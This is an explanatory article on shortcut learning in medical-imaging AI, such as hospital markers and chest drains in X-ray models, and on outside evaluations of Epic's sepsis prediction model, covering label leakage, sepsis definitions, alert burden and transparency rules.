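Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, note that two features that reduce the error equally well are equally good by the training objective. But one of them is usually easier to learn. The marker looks much the same in every picture from a hospital, so successive batches of examples push the weights in the same direction. Pneumonia may appear as a faint haze anywhere in either lung, partly hidden by the ribs or the heart, and it resembles several other conditions. The weight changes that help the network recognise it therefore partly cancel out, and the network learns it more slowly.

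Learning one cue early also slows the network's learning of others. With the error measure that developers normally use for yes-or-no labels, each correction during training is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. Suppose the marker matches the label perfectly and the network already uses it to give sick patients a probability of 0.99. The gap is then 0.01, compared with 0.50 for a network that is still guessing, so the corrections that would teach it to recognise the haze are 50 times smaller.

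With pneumonia rates of 40% and 4%, predictions based on the marker alone would still contain many errors, so a real network would probably learn some signs of pneumonia as well. The shortcut is then harder to notice because the model works to some extent.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

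The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They tested all three on new patients, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

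An internal validation of the third network would have given an AUC of 0.931. Within each hospital, however, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. Its higher AUC came from comparing patients from different hospitals. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of the sick-healthy pairs in the pooled test set consist of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, and anything that raises the scores of Mount Sinai X-rays in general gets those pairs right. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

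The pooled network was still of some use elsewhere. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89. It would have been a mistake to expect the network to score 0.931 there.

These results suggest a shortcut but do not prove it, so Zech and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases that came from each hospital changed.

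| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, the networks did equally well on X-rays from their two training hospitals and on those from Indiana. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the networks scored on X-rays from the training hospitals, but their scores in Indiana did not improve. It is less certain that relying on the hospital made the networks worse in Indiana, because each Indiana score could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

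To find out how a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained a separate one solely to identify where an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but cropping out the corners would not have hidden the source. In a grid of 49 regions covering each NIH image, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. This somewhat understates how much of the picture a network needs, because each region in its last layers also draws on its surroundings. Still, traces of the hospital seem to be nearly everywhere in the picture, perhaps because of how its equipment processes and compresses images.

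Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

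### COVID-19 models that relied on the source of the image

In Zech's data, both hospitals had some sick and some healthy patients, but in 2020 many developers trained COVID-19 models on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. A network could then label almost all the training X-rays correctly by recognising their source, so training did little to make it learn anything else.

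Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited models of this kind in a 2021 paper, which is also a chapter of DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024). They rebuilt a typical dataset by combining the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech used with 408 from an online COVID-19 collection, many of them cut out of scientific publications. A second dataset combined 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 96,270 earlier X-rays of people without the disease, all from one region of Spain.

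A network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish data. A network trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. The gap remained when the team tried much simpler models and other network designs, including three that other researchers had built specifically for COVID-19.

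To find the shortcuts, the researchers first examined heatmaps, which often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders, as well as the lungs. They then trained networks to alter COVID-negative X-rays so that a second network could not tell them from positive ones, and to do the reverse. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as expected from a real sign of COVID-19, but their markers and borders had also changed.

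Finally, the team edited X-rays. In one case they pasted the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, and the model's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive X-ray only from 99.995% to about 99%, so other cues in that image must have kept the model's estimate high. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size, and the team found the same pattern in a random sample of X-rays.

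Cropping the X-rays to their central 75% did not improve the results on outside data, so the markers could not have been the only shortcut. DeGrave and his colleagues concluded that the networks had many shortcuts available and could rely on another when one was removed.

### Chest drains and refried beans

Some shortcuts come from treatment rather than from the hospital's equipment. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the collapse can be subtle.

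*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a radiologist's review of the errors made by a network trained on the NIH collection. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed were in patients without a drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUC was 0.940 for cases with a drain and 0.770 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC was still 0.87.

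The patients without drains are the ones who need the model, because nobody has treated them yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, this shortcut results from treatment that doctors had already given. People could read the asthma rule directly, but they had to look through the network's mistakes to find this shortcut.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a similar pattern in two collections of X-rays. Networks gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to patients with drains, whether or not they had the condition and whether they were men or women. More severe disease in patients with drains cannot explain the higher scores among those without a pneumothorax.

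A network can also learn to predict something that an image could not plausibly show. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a 2024 experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and its heatmaps marked parts of the knee as though they were relevant. It probably relied on the patient's region, age, sex or background, which networks can often infer from a scan, or on the clinic that took the X-ray, since eating habits can vary with any of these. A reader who did not know the task was absurd might have taken the score and the heatmap as evidence of a discovery.

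### Newer models with the same problem

Researchers have known about shortcuts for years, but recent models still rely on them. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined networks that predict a tumour's molecular properties from microscope images of its tissue. Doctors use these properties to choose a treatment, and normally need a laboratory test to find them. The study covered more than 8,000 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer.

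One target was a mutation in the BRAF gene. It often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour's cells cannot repair certain copying errors in their DNA. A network that only detects MSI can therefore seem to detect the mutation. Among tumours that all have MSI, such a network would do no better than guessing, just as the marker model does within one hospital. When the researchers tested the networks within groups of this kind, accuracy fell substantially, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

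Shortcuts might not explain the whole drop, since tumours within a group are more alike and may be harder to tell apart anyway. A comparison with a simple alternative is easier to interpret. For some predictions, the networks reached accuracy scores of just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which a pathologist already assesses by eye, reached about 75%. A hospital that bought such a model would gain at most the difference.

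Larger models that learn from images and text together also have this problem. Developers train them on large collections and then adapt them to many tasks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in the original model can spread to all the adapted versions. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that such models can have good average accuracy but do very badly on particular findings. It confirmed its main result on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, so poor labels are an unlikely explanation.

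The evidence for drains is more mixed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues cite earlier work in which six image-and-text models all did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. They tested one of the six, MedCLIP, by training a simple classifier on its internal numbers. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in 2019. They also found other signs of a shortcut inside the model, and some of their drain labels were wrong, which could have hidden a larger gap.

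### Why a score changes at a new hospital

A new hospital can differ from the old one in its equipment, its patients and how common the disease is. These shifts have different effects and need different remedies.

The same patient would produce a different image on different equipment. The scanner may be sharper or noisier, or the archive may store images with the tones reversed. A model that never used a shortcut can still fail on such images because it learned what disease looks like on another machine. Processing the images differently may be enough to fix this.

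A different patient mix can lower a model's score even if the machine is the same and the model reads each image as well as anybody could. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and NIH's were 47. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for people too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. Milder disease is harder to see, and older patients have more conditions that resemble it.

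A change in disease frequency alone does not affect sensitivity, specificity or AUC if sick patients look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. But it does change the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% is used at the two hospitals in the opening example, 73% of the patients it flags at the first will have pneumonia, but only 14% at the second. The model's predicted probabilities will also be wrong at one or both hospitals, although developers can correct them fairly easily once they know the local rate of pneumonia.

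Labels can also differ between hospitals. For the Mount Sinai X-rays, Zech and colleagues counted a case as positive when the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a broader rule than at the other two sites. A model's score can therefore drop at a new hospital just because positive cases are defined differently there.

Several things change at once when a model moves to another hospital. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. It cannot have learned to tell the two hospitals apart, because it saw no NIH images in training. It may have relied on differences between Mount Sinai's wards, or the drop may reflect NIH's younger patients, different scanners or stricter labels. The lower score shows that the Mount Sinai figure does not apply at NIH, but it does not show what needs fixing.

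Finding the cause requires holding the other factors constant. Hospitals could scan the same patients on two machines, compare patients of similar age and severity, or have the same doctors label both sets of images. DeGrave's team ran a similar check on the labels. They suspected that the Spanish data might include infected people with normal lungs, so they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted, which made the labels an unlikely explanation.

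An unchanged score across hospitals does not prove that a model detects the disease itself. Suppose a model detects only chest drains, which are present in 80% of patients with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and 10% of other patients. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90% and its AUC is 0.85. The AUC will be the same at every hospital with those rates of drain use. But the model will miss every pneumothorax in an emergency department, because patients arrive there without drains.

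The COVID-19 study found that men made up a larger share of the infected patients in both datasets, and that networks of the same design could determine a patient's sex from either source's X-rays with great accuracy. A COVID-19 model that used sex as a cue would therefore keep some of its advantage when tested on the other dataset, so part of the external AUC of 0.76 may also be due to shortcuts. The direction of the X-ray beam was a cue that did not carry over, because front-to-back images were less common in the COVID-19 collection than among the NIH X-rays (26% against 40%), but much more common among the Spanish patients with COVID-19 than among those without it (58% against 5%).

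### Looking for shortcuts

The most direct method is to test the model by subgroup. Besides the drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is most likely to miss. The 90.0% figure is imprecise because it is based on 38 patients, a common problem when the most important subgroup is small.

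Someone has to decide in advance which subgroups to label, or notice a pattern in the mistakes. *Hidden Stratification* also tried to automate the search by having a program cluster X-rays according to the network's internal numbers. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the patients in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On X-rays of bones and joints, however, the clusters did not separate the groups the researchers already knew to be easy or hard.

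*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training tends to make a network discard variation that does not help with its task, so the property that causes the errors may be missing from the numbers that the program sorts. Testing by recorded categories such as age or sex does not help either if the property, such as a particular kind of image noise, was not recorded.

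Subgroup labels can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues used a program to label drains in patients without a pneumothorax. They checked five of the images themselves and found drains in three that the program had labelled as having none. A gap between groups may also arise because one group has harder cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* deals with this by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels before comparing them.

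Altering the images comes closer to showing cause and effect. If only the marker changes and the answer changes with it, the marker influenced the answer. But an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, and a network can react to the editing itself. DeGrave used random patches to control for this. Researchers can also cover the medically relevant part of the image and test whether the model still works. In one study that DeGrave cites, COVID-19 models stayed accurate when given only the borders of the X-rays, which show no lung.

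Covering parts of the picture cannot reveal every shortcut. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but nothing suspicious in the scores of a network for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease. That network may have had no shortcut, or it may have relied on an irrelevant feature in the optic disc, since covering the disc removes both such features and the signs of glaucoma.

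Researchers can also examine a model with probes, which are small classifiers each trained on one layer of a network, like the one that recovered patients' race, sex or age from chest X-ray models. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP and measured each one's confidence by how far its answers were from 50%. For pneumothorax, confidence rose sharply from the thirteenth block of layers onwards. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, confidence had risen in late layers for objects in one spot, such as a coloured square, and in early layers for noise spread across the whole picture. The late rise for pneumothorax is therefore consistent with the model detecting a chest drain, but it is weak evidence on its own because a network that recognises the collapsed lung itself in its later layers could produce the same pattern.

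Probes have a more basic limit, which Fel and colleagues describe as the difference between what a network represents and what it relies on. A network may contain a patient's sex in its internal numbers without using it for the diagnosis. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change that information and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Removing shortcuts

Once the developers know the shortcut, they can rebalance the training data so that it no longer predicts the label. In the opening example, they could show the network each of the second hospital's 40 pneumonia X-rays 16 times. That gives 640 positive images and 960 negative ones, so 40% are positive, as at the first hospital. The marker's AUC falls to 0.50, and the network can no longer use it to reduce the error. However, the 640 images still show only 40 patients, whose X-rays the network may memorise.

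Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with several other methods. In one test, they trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using images selected so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. They then reversed this link in one of the test sets. An ordinary network's AUC was 0.79 on the usual test set and 0.46 on the reversed one, slightly worse than guessing. With rebalancing, the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.84.

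A popular alternative, which Yang and colleagues tried on demographic cues, is to penalise the model when a second network can detect the shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used this method to make a pneumonia model ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, and the model did better at outside hospitals. In Müller and Berens's test, the same kind of method reached only 0.64 on the reversed images.

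Their most consistent results came from combining rebalancing with a different penalty. They divided the network's internal numbers into one part for the disease and one for the patient's sex, and penalised any statistical link between the two. On the reversed chest X-rays this reached 0.85, practically the same as rebalancing alone, but the disease part contained less information about the patient's sex. A simple classifier could identify sex from that part 85% of the time in the ordinary network, 67% after rebalancing and 54% with the combination, where guessing would give 50%. On retinal scans with an artificial pattern as the shortcut, the combination was also more accurate than rebalancing alone, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.90 on the reversed images.

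The 95% link was much stronger than most real ones, and all these methods need the shortcut to be labelled on at least some of the images. Fel and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, try to avoid this labelling by having a program search a network's internal features for suspicious ones. They then penalise the network for relying on those features, but not for representing them. They report that, on a deliberately difficult version of a public chest X-ray collection, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients was the highest possible in the test. Nobody has yet shown that this works for an unknown shortcut at a new hospital.

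Better data can remove many shortcuts, including ones that nobody has identified. DeGrave's team built a third dataset in which the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same Spanish hospitals during the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish dataset, but the network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the outside data, compared with 0.70 before. The network's score on images from its own dataset was also much closer to its score on the outside data. Its heatmaps concentrated more on the lungs, though they still marked some irrelevant areas.

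Even if all the patients came from the same hospital, a model could still identify the sick ones by their chest drains, because doctors seldom insert drains in other patients. To prevent this, developers would need X-rays taken before treatment.

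## A sepsis alert that scored worse when outsiders tested it

Developers can train an X-ray model on pictures taken before treatment. It is harder to limit a model to pre-treatment data when it follows a patient's electronic record through a hospital stay, because doctors keep adding orders to the record. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

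Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids help, but the first signs, such as a fever and a fast pulse, can also come from a minor infection. Epic Systems sells electronic record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

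### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model produced alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. The other numbers in the table are calculated by subtraction.

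| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 843 of the 6,971 alerted patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they ignored every repeat alert. Neither an alert nor its absence was much of a guide to whether a patient had sepsis. The chance was 6.6% across all patients, 12.1% for those with an alert, and 5.4% for those without one.

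Most of the 843 didn't need the alert either. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert flagged 38 patients in all for each one whose treatment it might have sped up. If each check took ten minutes, that would be more than six hours of work. The ratio might be better at a hospital whose staff were slower to spot sepsis.

Nurses and doctors who learn that seven in eight alerts are false tend to respond more slowly or dismiss alerts without reading them. This is called alert fatigue. It is a fairly sensible response to a bad alarm, but the one real case in eight looks the same on the screen as the false ones. Alert fatigue can also slow the response to better alarms. Staff who take every alert seriously have less time for other patients and may give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

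### Orders that give the answer away

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. The orders go into the record, and the model's score jumps at 2:15. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later compares the score with the criteria will count a successful warning 45 minutes early, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

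Researchers use the term "label leakage" when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer that nobody would have when the prediction is needed. The Epic model was vulnerable to this because its inputs, about 50 in all, included medication orders, according to the Healthcare IT News interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan centre, each time discarding more of the later data. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for patients who may be going into shock) as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

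| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model in the first row scores well but would be useless on a ward, because many of its "predictions" came after the event. The last row is the relevant one for a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. In that row, the AUC is no better than guessing, and 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients (4.9%).

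In 85% of the sepsis stays, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Blood culture orders had the largest effect on the AUC, which fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before a culture order. Doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. This difference makes sense because a doctor who orders a blood culture usually suspects an infection, whereas patients get fluids for many reasons. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data probably encode the clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

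Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the model also has less data early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record when the first telltale order appeared, and 79 when the criteria were met. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the shorter record lowered both models' AUCs equally, it explains 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and leakage explains the remaining 0.06.

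The scoring method may also have contributed to the drop. Each patient's result was their highest score during the period counted. For a septic patient, that period could end within hours of admission, while for a patient who never had sepsis or any of the orders, it ran until discharge, which gave the score many more chances to spike. This could push an AUC slightly below 0.5 even if the model were uninformative. The study also covered only one medical centre. Whatever caused the drop, the model did not work as an early warning there.

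### What counts as sepsis

No test can confirm whether a patient has sepsis, or when it began, the way a biopsy can confirm whether a mole is cancerous. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition, and their choice affects the alert's score.

Epic had trained its first model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and treated each case as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the 2021 study, objected that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. Under a billing-based definition, a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as healthy, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. His team used a public-health surveillance definition, combined with one that required a diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ damage close together in time. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was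 not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

Epic has since adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. When researchers apply it to hospital records, they count a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened markedly around the time of a suspected infection. They count an infection as suspected if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The definition therefore still leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, the patients an alert should find.

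Sepsis-3 may also set the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that gives two hours' notice of that onset would count as early in a study, but its warning would come five hours after the average time these clinicians chose. However, clinicians may recognise sepsis sooner in a written case than on a ward.

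### Alerts during COVID-19

A model can also start to send too many alerts without getting worse at ranking patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 admissions. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled routine operations. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

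COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, as other serious infections do, and the patients whose operations were cancelled would mostly have had low scores. Yet Kamran and colleagues cite work in which the model separated septic from other patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If every score on a ward rises by three points, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but many more patients cross a fixed threshold. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change, even though its nurses were receiving twice as many alerts per patient.

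### Epic's answer and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

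*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, pooled three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not a fluke. Chance explained almost none of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any particular hospital.

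In 2022 Epic released a second version, which replaced the first version's logistic regression, with its penalty on large weights, with many small decision trees, each added to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before turning it on.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four American health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

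| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row is the most encouraging because the AUC hardly fell when the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The original model's AUC had fallen sharply in a similar test in 2024. The new version also beat the old one at every site. At the same 60% sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the patients flagged by the old model had sepsis, and the new version roughly doubled that share.

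A hospital can't copy its neighbour's alert threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan has to set it at 14 to catch the same share. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because only 1.8% of the patients counted there had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

Some of the high AUCs probably reflect an easier task. The study included people who visited an emergency department and went home within hours, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis. Even the original model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 on these data. The researchers also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises against relying on the score that early. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there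 from 60% to about 42%.

The alerts were live, so they could also have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis. A culture and antibiotics count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, so a doctor who orders them in response to an alert makes that alert more likely to be scored as correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not rise after the switch, which suggests the effect was not large.

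If staff want to act on sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, and every score above the threshold counts as an alert, they still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Silencing repeats for eight hours cuts the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate 2026 evaluation of 31,951 stays, found similar results when it counted patients, with an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62%, and about six false alerts for each true one.

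As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Whether patients do better

The 2026 study did not examine whether alerts saved lives. There is some evidence on how the original model affected treatment, but it conflicts. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised comparison in an emergency department, where alerts led to earlier antibiotics and shorter stays. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the study tested the model together with a second person who could chase the prescription. Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran's team, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A mediocre model may still help if it gets somebody to look at the right patient at a busy moment, which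 an AUC cannot measure.

There is more evidence about deaths for a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. TREWS asks a doctor or nurse to open each alert and confirm or dismiss it. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and concentrated on 6,877 with sepsis who had triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% lower in relative terms, where staff confirmed the alert within three hours than where they did not. Patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

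That is much closer to what a hospital wants to know than an AUC. But nobody randomly assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In an invented example where responding quickly has no effect, 1,000 patients have textbook symptoms and 10% of them will die, while another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and 20% of them will die. Staff promptly confirm 70% of the textbook cases and 30% of the confusing ones. Of the 1,000 patients with a prompt confirmation, 130 die, compared with 170 of the 1,000 others. That difference of 4 percentage points is slightly larger than the one Adams and colleagues reported.

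Their adjustment would remove such a gap if the record captured everything that made a case confusing, but it captures a doctor's bedside impression poorly, even though it captures temperature and blood pressure well. The study also compared two groups of patients who all had alerts, so it estimates the benefit of a quick response and is weaker evidence of how many people would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS.

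Other studies have had similar results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 of them and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems, but no significant difference in admissions to intensive care. The alerts varied widely in design, and hospitals often train staff in treating sepsis when they install one. Trials that randomise patients or wards would separate the effect of the alert from that of the training.

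### Secrecy and complexity

The first Epic model was a weighted sum of about 50 inputs. Rudin would call such a model interpretable if its inputs and weights were public, but it was a black box to the hospitals that used it. An Epic engineer could have looked up the weight on antibiotic orders in a minute. Kamran's team had to infer the likely role of those orders from tens of thousands of hospital stays, and could only hypothesise that using antibiotics as an input was part of the problem.

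Anyone can run or retrain a published neural network but still can't see why it produces a given output, so this kind of opacity blocks different checks than secrecy does.

| Check by an outsider | Secret but simple model | Public but complex model |
|---|---|---|
| See which inputs it uses | no | yes |
| Read how much each input counts | no | no |
| Test it before buying | only with the seller's help | yes |
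| Compare its scores with outcomes where it is in use | yes | yes |
| Remove a suspicious input and retrain | no | yes |

Researchers discovered the fault by the method in the fourth row. Michigan could validate the model externally despite its secrecy because it had a licence and kept the scores. But the secrecy meant that the test came after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, and that outsiders could show poor performance more easily than explain or repair it. The revised version is harder to check in both respects, since it is proprietary and its many trees don't reduce to a list of weights. The 2026 study cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as its source for the company's own test results.

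### American disclosure rules

For a short time, federal rules addressed the secrecy. In December 2023 the US health department finalised a requirement, known as HTI-1, for predictive tools that come with certified record software. Developers had to give users what officials called an AI model card for each tool, with facts including its purpose, its inputs and how the developer had tested it. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

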